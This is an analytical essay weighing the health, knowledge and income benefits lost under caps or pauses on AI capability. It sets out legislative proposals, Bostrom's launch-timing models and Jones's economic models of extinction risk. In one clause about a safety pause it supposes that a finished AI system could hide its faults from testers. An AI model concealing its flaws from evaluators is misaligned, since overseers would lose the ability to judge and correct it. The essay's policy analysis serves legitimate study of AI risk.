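# The benefits forgone by capping AI capability

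## What a cap on AI would withhold and how the loss is counted

A cap on AI capability is a rule that allows AI up to roughly human level and forbids stronger general systems. Its supporters want to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. But a cap would also delay or prevent the benefits of superhuman AI, a general system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers call such a system superintelligence, and those who favor building it expect cures, discoveries and wealth. People who agree on every fact about the technology can still disagree about the cap because they count the loss of these benefits differently.

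### What a cap forbids and what stays in use

Most of today's AI would survive a cap, including chatbots, coding assistants, and narrow tools that may be superhuman at one task or in one field but lack general competence or independent action. A cap would allow a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, even if it does so better than any chemist, but not a system that could do the chemist's whole job and nearly everyone else's better than they can. Politicians who want a ban stress how much AI would remain available. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," the Texas congressman Greg Casar told reporters, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

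Unlike a cap, a pause halts development at whatever level the laboratories have reached, for a fixed time or until some event. The signatories of a 2023 open letter, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model at the time and fell well short of human level at most work. A permanent ban and a cap both forbid a particular kind of system, but only a cap can include a condition for its own removal.

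The best-known proposal of this sort is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". They would lift it only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that such development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The one-sentence text sets no date and no test for either condition, so nobody can say in advance how long the prohibition would last. The institute does not oppose AI as such, and says in its release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that AI tools could help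 solve humanity's most pressing problems.

In the United States, a bill from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced it on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause would end once a new federal regulator is running and has written safety rules, but only a new act of Congress could undo the ban. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and that the House and Senate versions were both still in committee in November. On 8 September, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Miotti, who campaigns for such bans, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction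 risk. We must ban it* that they need not affect AI for defence, science or economic competition.

The third proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits would rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. This cap starts higher than the other two because it allows some superintelligence from the outset. It is also the vaguest of the three. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would lie, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

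Slowing AI development is different from capping it. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants laws that would hold back the most capable models until safety work catches up, but he has called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported. Under his plan, the limit on capability would keep rising as long as safety work kept pace.

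What a cap withholds depends heavily on where the line falls. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines the forbidden systems as those that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, this would ban an AI that was only as good as a competent human researcher, though millions of copies of it might greatly speed up medical progress. The Statement's definition would leave that system legal.

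Recent results make the line harder to draw. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of computation, some of them better than published designs by a factor of ten or more. An automated evaluator scored each attempt and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds. In November the company disclosed that unreleased models had helped develop a new algorithm relevant to lattice-based cryptography, a family of encryption methods. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, which describes both results, relies on Anthropic's own account of them. If that account is right, AI in late 2026 already exceeds published human work on some research problems, at least where a machine can check the answer. These results fall short of superhuman performance at nearly all intellectual work,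 but they suggest that systems will reach human level at different times in different fields, and that a regulator would have to judge systems that are far above the line in one subject and below it in another.

### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

The forgone benefits fall under health, knowledge and income. Health gets the most attention. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful vigour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and to raise economic growth greatly. Altman and Brockman say that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments. Amodei, Altman and Brockman all lead companies that sell the technology, so their claims deserve some discount.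 A cap would also withhold only the part of these gains that needs AI more capable than the cap allows. The size of that part is disputed, since some people think narrow tools could supply most of the gains.

A cap on AI can postpone a benefit for humanity and deny it entirely to some individuals. Suppose a cap delays a cure for Alzheimer's disease from 2035 to 2045. Humanity gets the cure ten years late, and everyone who falls ill after 2045 is as well off as they would have been without the cap. But a woman who dies of the disease in 2040 never gets the cure. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of an illness that medicine learned to cure only a few years later.

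Delaying income or knowledge usually causes a partial loss. A family that spends ten more years in poverty does not get those years back when growth arrives, though it may still enjoy the wealth later. Most knowledge is simply postponed. A theorem proved in 2045 is as true as it would have been in 2035, and the main loss is whatever people could have built with it in between. A person who dies during the delay loses the benefits entirely, which is why people debating caps so often return to mortality.

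All of this assumes that the cap ends. Under a permanent ban, everybody loses every postponed benefit. The same is true if a temporary ban becomes entrenched, meaning that it stays in force after its stated reason or date has passed.

### The terms of the count

Anyone weighing these losses must first decide whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad according to how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. If a cap delays a rejuvenation treatment and an 80-year-old dies who would otherwise have lived to receive it, that death is a clear loss on this view. On an impersonal view, the good lives of possible future people count as well, whoever they turn out to be. Extinction this century would then be a loss because of the people who might have lived in 2300, even though none of them exists now. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his paper and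 leaves the impersonal view for future work.

If a person's yearly chance of dying stays constant, their remaining life expectancy is one divided by that chance. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a yearly chance of about 0.07 percent, so someone who stayed at that level of risk could expect to live about 1,400 more years (1 ÷ 0.0007). Bostrom uses this figure for life after superintelligence, assuming that medicine could hold everyone's body at that age.

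A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less. At 3 percent, a year of life thirty years from now is worth about 0.41 of a year today. At the same rate, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 present years (own arithmetic). Someone who discounts at 3 percent therefore has much less reason to hurry towards a very long life than someone who does not discount.

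The last pair of terms concerns the gamble itself. Launch risk is the probability that deploying superhuman AI at a given date kills everyone. Break-even risk is the launch risk at which going ahead and holding back are equally good on a given view. If people have L₀ years left without superhuman AI and L₁ years with it, and nothing but life-years counts, going ahead is better whenever

(1 − launch risk) × L₁ > L₀,

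and the break-even risk is 1 − L₀/L₁. If AI would lengthen the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, that comes to one in three. With 1,400 years in place of 60, Bostrom arrives at 97 percent. The formula compares launching now with never launching, so it cannot show whether a short wait would be better still; Bostrom has a separate timing model for that question.

### A rough comparison

The simplest way to compare the two sides is to count deaths. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024), based on United Nations projections, gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day. IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock* uses the same projections but gives a slightly higher figure, 63.1 million a year. An estimate of about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, is accurate enough for this comparison.

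The other side of the comparison is the risk of extinction. World population was around 8.2 billion in 2025, according to Our World in Data (2023), so a one percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 82 million expected deaths (the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they do). At 62 million deaths a year from all causes, one percentage point of extinction risk equals roughly 16 months of deaths (own arithmetic).

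If superhuman AI stopped every death from the day of its launch, a 16-month delay would have to lower the launch risk by more than one percentage point to justify the lives lost in the meantime, and a one-year delay by about three quarters of a point. By this count, removing a 10 percent risk would justify about 13 years of delay, while removing a 0.1 percent risk would justify only seven weeks. Altman, by contrast, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that it made no difference whether people put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent, since none of these was "remotely acceptable".

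The result depends on using the actual number of deaths. About 0.76 percent of the world's people die each year. If everyone faced the same constant risk of death and could expect to live 40 more years, 2.5 percent would die each year, or 205 million people, and the 16 months would shrink to less than five. The real figure is much lower because many people are young and the risk of dying rises steeply with age. Timing models that assume a constant risk, as Bostrom's does, can therefore overstate how many people die in the first years of a delay. The United Nations projects that yearly deaths will nearly double by 2100, which would narrow the gap.

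### What the comparison leaves out

Counting deaths gives each one the same weight, but the people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old, whereas extinction would also kill every child. Suppose an ordinary death costs 20 years of life on average and a death by extinction costs 40. One percentage point of extinction risk then equals about 32 months of ordinary deaths instead of 16. But this correction assumes that lifespans stay as they are. The more AI is expected to extend life, the more an old person loses by dying during a delay. If superhuman AI could make an 85-year-old young again, one who died during the delay would lose as many centuries as a child would, and the figure would return to 16 months.

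The 82 million counts only people alive now, not future people. At the present rate of about 132 million births a year, the next century would bring some 13 billion more people, and a one percent chance that they never live adds another 132 million expected lives. Including that century raises the 16 months to about three and a half years. On an impersonal view there is no reason to stop at a century, and the number can grow until hardly any delay looks too long. On a strict person-affecting view most of these additions count for nothing, and better mortality statistics could not settle which view is right.

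The assumption that AI would prevent every death is too generous. Some deaths come from accidents and violence, new treatments take years to reach patients, and narrow tools permitted under a cap might prevent some of the deaths anyway. If superhuman AI would have prevented half of the deaths during the delay, one percentage point of risk is worth 32 months of waiting. If it would have prevented a quarter, one point is worth more than five years. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues what people want from it, could also help avert wars and counter new bioweapons. If he is right, a longer wait leaves humanity exposed for longer to catastrophes unrelated to AI, and the yearly count of ordinary deaths understates the harm of delay because it omits that risk.

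## The case for speed on behalf of people alive today

In his working paper, Bostrom argues that people now alive should want superhuman AI fairly soon, even at a high risk that it kills them all. He is responding in part to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Nearly everyone alive in 2026 will be dead by 2126 even if AI never harms them. If only their interests count, a permanent ban is also a policy under which they all die, though later and at different times.

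### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal heart attack. The surgery might kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. He can sensibly accept a risk that would be crazy for a healthy person. Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks this gets the starting point wrong, because a roulette player would be fine if he put the gun down.

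The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, who may become available next month, but he may die before then. His best choice depends on four factors, each of which is a parameter in Bostrom's models: how quickly his heart is failing, how much safer the operation will become, how much he cares about distant years and how much he dislikes risk.

The comparison between launching a superintelligence and having heart surgery is weaker in two places. A heart surgeon can say how many earlier patients died, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before, so any figure for the launch risk is a guess. A launch also risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would refuse, while the patient risks only his own. But the comparison shows that we should count the danger of doing nothing, which many arguments for a ban leave out.

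### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from the global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and rounding.

Bostrom puts life expectancy with superintelligence at 1,400 years, the average for people who never age past their early twenties and therefore die mostly from accidents and other external causes. In rich countries, 0.05 to 0.08 percent of people that age die each year, so the average could be between 1,250 and 2,000 years (own arithmetic). He calls his figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

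These two figures give the break-even risk of about 97 percent. At exactly 97 percent, the expected lifespan after a launch is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years. That average combines a 97 percent chance that everybody dies at once with a 3 percent chance that everybody lives for many centuries, so hardly anyone would live for about 42 years.

Better years raise the limit as well as longer ones. If AI added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the limit would be one in three, but it would be 67 percent if each year were also twice as good. Bostrom compares lives of different quality by giving each year a weight, q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it, so that the break-even risk becomes

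1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch.

Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. But a commenter called cousin_it on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected to Bostrom that the powerful might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model leaves out such outcomes because it assumes that every launch ends in either extinction or a long, healthy life. Someone who gives real weight to outcomes worse than death should accept less risk than the formula allows, even if they don't care about future generations.

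### How long to wait

Most people who want to hold AI back hope that the time will make it safer. Bostrom's second model therefore lets the launch risk fall from year to year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. If the launch comes t years from now, a person alive today can expect

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

more years of life. The first term is the time that this person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive on the launch date, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The symbols are:

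- m₀, the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which is 1/40 or 0.025
- m₁, the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400 or about 0.0007
- p₀, the launch risk if the launch took place today
- r, the speed at which safety work shrinks that risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the delay with the highest life expectancy:

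t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year and a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, the bracketed term is 0.2 × 0.1304 / 0.0243, or 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a delay of about 0.7 years, or 8 months. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the bracketed term is 2.68 and the delay is about 9.4 years (own arithmetic). Bostrom's table gives 8.1 months and 9.4 years for these two cases.

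Both launches, even the one in the patient version of the calculation, happen when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to just under 19 percent. By then, another year of waiting would lose more expected life to ordinary deaths than the added safety would save.

Launching too early when the risk is high is a much worse error than waiting too long when it is low. Starting from a 20 percent risk, an immediate launch gives 1,120 expected years, the optimal eight-month wait gives 1,121, and a five-year wait gives 1,094, only about 2 percent below the optimum. Starting from a 50 percent risk, an immediate launch gives 700 years and the optimal 9.4-year wait gives 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die in the meantime. Someone who thinks 20 and 50 percent equally likely should plan as if the risk were 35 percent and wait about six years (own arithmetic).

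Long waits make sense only when safety improves at a moderate rate. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work cuts it by just 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk while 2.5 percent of people die, so it is best to launch at once. If safety work cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, it falls to about 1 percent after 1.7 years, and waiting longer gains little. For a 50 percent initial risk, the longest wait in Bostrom's table is 9.4 years, when safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year.

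Extreme initial risks are an exception. With a 99 percent risk and no safety progress, a launch offers 14 expected years against 40 without it, so people should never launch. With the same risk and progress of 1 percent a year, the best delay is 35.5 years. (For 95 percent the table prints 14.3 years, the same as for 80 percent. The formula gives 31.4, so this is probably a misprint.)

Two of the inputs matter a great deal, and one is whether superhuman AI can cure ageing. If it raised average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the best delays would grow from 0.7 and 9.4 years to about 11 and 20 years. At 200 years, the best delays would be 2.5 and 11 years, close to Bostrom's results (own arithmetic). Much of the case for haste therefore disappears if people still grow old, but it hardly matters whether average remaining life would be several hundred years or 1,400.

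The other assumption is the death rate before launch. Bostrom uses a constant risk of death that implies 2.5 percent of people die every year, while the actual figure is 0.76 percent. Putting the actual figure into the same formula raises the best delay to about 11 years if the risk from AI starts at 20 percent, and about 20 years if it starts at 50 percent (own arithmetic). The correct values are somewhat lower, because today's population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise. Still, the difference between eight months and roughly a decade comes entirely from this simplification, which Bostrom makes for convenience. None of his other assumptions shortens the delay as much without an argument about AI.

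### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their future. The table shows the best delay in three cases, and the changes accumulate from row to row.

| | 20% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 10% a year | 50% initial risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | launch at once |
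| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | launch at once |
| Moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

In the now-or-never choice, the break-even risk of 97 percent holds only for someone who values a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year. At a 3 percent annual discount rate, the 1,400 years shrink to about 33 present years, but the ordinary 40 shrink only to about 18, so the break-even risk drops to 44 percent (own arithmetic).

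Bostrom concludes that discounting "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high". This is right when safety improves by 10 percent a year or more, since no delay in his table for a 3 percent discount rate then exceeds 18 years. It is wrong when safety improves more slowly and the initial risk is 50 percent or higher. The table then gives delays of 29 to 97 years if safety improves by 1 percent a year, and more than a century if it improves by 0.1 percent.

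If superhuman AI would also make life better, people have more reason to launch early. A higher discount rate can then shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. When life after launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 to 5 percent shortens the wait in the middle column from 7.7 to 6.7 to 5.7 years. Without the improvement in quality, the same increases lengthen it from 10.4 to 11.3 to 12.5 years.

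The prospect of a better future justifies haste only up to a point, because it also means there is more to lose by launching too soon. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, someone with a 3 percent discount rate who faced a 50 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year should wait about 3.6 years (own arithmetic). Beyond a certain point, the value of that future no longer affects the decision, which depends only on whether a person is more likely to miss it by dying early or by launching too soon.

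Risk aversion lengthens the wait. Few people would flip a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot, although the average is the same either way. Bostrom captures this with a standard formula in which x discounted, quality-weighted years have a value of

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

The higher γ is, the less an extra year adds to a life that is already long. He takes his central value of 0.26 from studies of how people trade off years of life, and also tries 0.15 and 0.35.

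These values imply only mild risk aversion. Ignoring discounting, a person with 40 years left and a γ of 0.26 would accept a coin flip between immediate death and 102 more years of life (own arithmetic). Anyone who would refuse is more risk-averse than the model assumes and should want to wait longer. The studies also dealt with ordinary lifespans, so they can't show how much people who had lived 500 years would want another 500.

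With all three features in place, the launch in the middle column still carries a risk of about 21 percent. Bostrom does report this in a separate table of risks at launch.

### Fast development and a late pause

The models so far treat safety work as equally productive every year. Bostrom doubts this, and his multiphase model drops the assumption. Phase 1 runs from now until developers could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment.

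During Phase 1, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can run it in a closed environment, look for how it fails, and use it for safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

He therefore divides the pause into four stages. The risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent for the following five years, and 2 percent after that. At these rates, the risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months. Over the next five years, at the 5 percent rate, it falls by only another 12 percent of the original risk (own arithmetic).

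The best time to end a pause tends to be when progress slows down. If AGI were available today and later progress ran at 5 percent a year, the best pause in Bostrom's table would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. These results assume a 3 percent discount rate and moderate risk aversion. With an initial risk of 50 percent, a launch after 1.3 years would still carry a 26 percent risk (own arithmetic).

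Bostrom also asks what a planner who could shorten Phase 1 should do. Suppose AGI would normally take 20 years, safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, and the initial risk is 50 percent. In his model, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch almost 19 years ahead of schedule. The launch risk would be about 26 percent, compared with about 10 percent under the ordinary schedule with an 11-month pause at the end. The riskier plan still comes out ahead because, at the assumed death rate, about 40 percent of people would die during the longer wait, and because discounting removes almost half the value of benefits that arrive two decades later (own arithmetic).

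He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should reach AGI quickly, then be ready to slow down before they scale it up and deploy it widely, as a ship slows before coming alongside the quay.

The two halves of this advice need different assumptions, and the "swift" half depends on the windfall. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect one, but he chose the rates and durations rather than measuring them. If most safety problems need slow basic research, or if the finished system is good at hiding its faults, hurrying through Phase 1 gives up years of safety progress for little benefit.

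The "slow" half works only if someone can hold back a finished system. Bostrom finds it unclear which developer is ahead and estimates the leader's advantage at a few months. That lead would cover the first and most productive part of the pause, but not the 1.3 years that his model often calls for. A pause that long would require rivals to agree to wait or governments to make them. Following only the first half of the advice would bring the dangerous stage sooner, with no pause once it arrived.

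In another version of the model, the launch date depends on the results of safety tests. At first the planner knows only that the risk is one of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. The system is tested each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its current risk. In a scenario where AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10 percent a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another scenario, where AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises slightly.

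Bostrom concludes that people should commit to responding to evidence instead of setting a fixed date. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

In Bostrom's multiphase model, a rule that stops all development below the forbidden level would keep researchers in Phase 1, where he thinks a year of work adds less safety. But if the human-level systems allowed under a cap are similar enough to the stronger ones it forbids, researchers could study them and gain part of the safety windfall while the cap was in force. We can't use his model to determine whether they could, because it treats AGI and superintelligence as a single launch.

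### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in the paper, so the figures above give no weight to the loss of all later generations. He also leaves out considerations he regards as important but "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds. In the LessWrong version, he explains that he set the impersonal analysis aside to keep the text from growing, and that he might never write it.

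He does not recommend a policy either. His models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, when in reality it depends on many developers and governments with conflicting aims. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, it might come too early and discredit later warnings, or push the work into military programmes and less careful countries. Developers might also stockpile computing power during a pause and then make a sudden, dangerous jump when it ends, or the pause might never end. He gives no probabilities for these dangers, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully more than reasons to reject one.

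The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would shorten the wait before launch. A major medical advance made without superhuman AI would lengthen the wait, because people would then lose less by waiting. Bostrom models such an advance but does not estimate how likely it is.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit complained in the LessWrong discussion that hardly anyone would keep these limits in mind. He expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the harbor slogan as general support for speeding up AI, then fall back on the narrow calculation when challenged. He also objected to the calculation itself, because ordinary people want more than healthy years. They want their children to do well and the world to continue, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit added that in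 a real operation the patient decides according to their own wishes, whereas here a planner adds up everybody's life-years and picks the date.

Bostrom conceded that the first point was "plausible", adding that the same was true of much of his other writing and that he had no particular talent for staying on message. He studies the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated view, or as one faction in a "moral parliament", where several ethical theories each get some of the votes. He would not endorse it as the whole truth about ethics.

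He replied to the surgery comparison by saying that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the odds. He accepted that people care about their children, which favours a later launch. But younger people also care about their parents, which favours an earlier one. He guesses in the paper that the two roughly cancel out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that the paper itself encourages the misreading, because its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this follows only if nobody but existing people matters. He also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Each of them faced certain death too, and by this logic each should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of living much longer. Bostrom replied that the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, already states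 the restriction, and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view they do not fully hold.

Kulveit's prediction was reasonable. In February 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted Bostrom's abstract without comment. The abstract mentions the person-affecting stance, but it also describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting" and omits the warning that the analysis supports no particular policy. In the working paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon, while the LessWrong version has "becomes plausible". The second wording fits his models better, because either a realistic death rate or a 3 percent discount rate changes several of their results from immediate launch to a wait of years or decades.

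## How much extinction risk economists would trade for growth and longer lives

Bostrom measures the benefits of superhuman AI in years of life. Economists who study the same gamble also count income, and they find that extra income justifies far less risk than extra life. The best-known analysis, *The A.I. Dilemma* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), asks how much extinction risk an imaginary planner who adds up everybody's wellbeing should accept if AI makes people much richer and perhaps longer-lived. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper, not the version published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

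### Ten percent growth at a yearly risk of extinction

In Jones's first model, people choose how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g of 10 percent a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, and each year there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. If people survive until the AI is switched off, they keep the income they have reached. To simplify the mathematics, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once.

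The planner should stop when another year of growth is no longer worth the added danger. That happens when

v(c) = g / δ,

where c is consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death puts the same value on their own. Spread over the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, this comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the average consumption of $40,000. So v is about 6 in the United States today.

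If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10. A year of life is worth only six years' consumption at the start, so the planner switches the AI on and runs it until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Jones applies to income the formula that Bostrom applies to years of life, with a constant added:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

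where u(c) is the wellbeing from a year at consumption c, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ is again risk aversion. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With logarithmic utility, v rises from 6 to 10 only when the logarithm of consumption rises by 4, making people 55 times richer. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or one in three. With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher, and the planner accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction.

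If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

This last result is fragile. Jones calls his two values for the yearly risk "completely made up", and the planner's decision changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent. The estimate of v matters as much. A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), puts average American consumption at $56,000. If a life is still worth $10 million, v drops to about 4.5, and a planner with logarithmic utility who faces a 2 percent yearly risk would run the AI for five years and accept a 10 percent chance of extinction (own arithmetic).

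The contrast between the two levels of risk aversion is more robust. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, the planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 80 years and accept a 55 percent chance of extinction. The planner with γ at 2 would still stop after about five years, accepting a 5 percent chance (own arithmetic).

### Why income saturates and added life does not

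Jones's second model simplifies the choice to adopting AI permanently or never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner discounts the future at a net rate of 1 percent. The table gives the break-even risk in percent.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite income, mortality halved |
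|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 57.2 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

With γ at 2, the planner would turn down infinite income because of an 8 percent risk of extinction. Even infinite income would raise the value of a year by only a sixth, from 6 at today's income to 7. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would close most of that gap within a century, so the planner gives up even less by refusing AI.

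Extra years of life have no such ceiling, because each one adds 6 or 7 units of utility however many came before it. At a 1 percent discount rate, halving the yearly risk of death raises a person's expected remaining life from 50 discounted years to 67. That gain alone would offset a 25 percent risk of extinction. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as "in the same units", since both change the chance of being alive.

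Longer lives account for nearly all of the 29 percent. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 percent, a planner with γ at 2 would still accept a 26 percent risk of extinction. If ordinary research or narrow tools halved mortality anyway, the same planner would accept a risk of only about 4 percent for the faster growth (own arithmetic). The economic case for running a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical progress, and it weakens considerably if medicine can make the same progress under a cap.

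The 10 percent growth rate may be too high, because tasks that AI cannot speed up could hold back the whole economy. This hardly matters for planners with γ of 2 or more, because even infinite growth would add little to welfare.

The income results depend heavily on γ. At 1.5, halfway between the two cases, the break-even risk for growth alone is about 10 percent (own arithmetic). Jones favors values above 1, partly because at 1 or below the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite income, which he finds "unappealing". Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner use the same kind of formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), but warn that it sets how much extinction risk humanity should accept using a number that describes how individuals spread their consumption over time. They call this "uncharted territory" and advise caution with their own results.

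Jones applies γ only to income, so apart from discounting later years, he values a person's second century as much as the first. Applying Bostrom's value of 0.26 to years of life lowers the risk people would accept for longer lives alone from 25 to 19 percent. But Jones assumes much shorter lifespans than Bostrom does. If people in his model could expect to live 1,400 years after AI instead of 200, the break-even risk with γ at 2 would be about 50 percent. The discount rate accounts for most of the remaining gap between that and Bostrom's 97 percent (own arithmetic).

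### Why poorer people would accept more risk

A thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so faster growth is worth more to people with low incomes. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. In the first model, that person would want to switch on the AI at any yearly risk below 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average would refuse at any yearly risk above 0.8 percent (own arithmetic).

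The direction of this effect is plausible, but the formula fails at low incomes. It gives life a negative value for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, one seventh of the American average. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to go on living.

Jones is also concerned that risk-tolerant entrepreneurs building AI may take gambles that the average person would refuse, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

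### The surprising effect of a low discount rate

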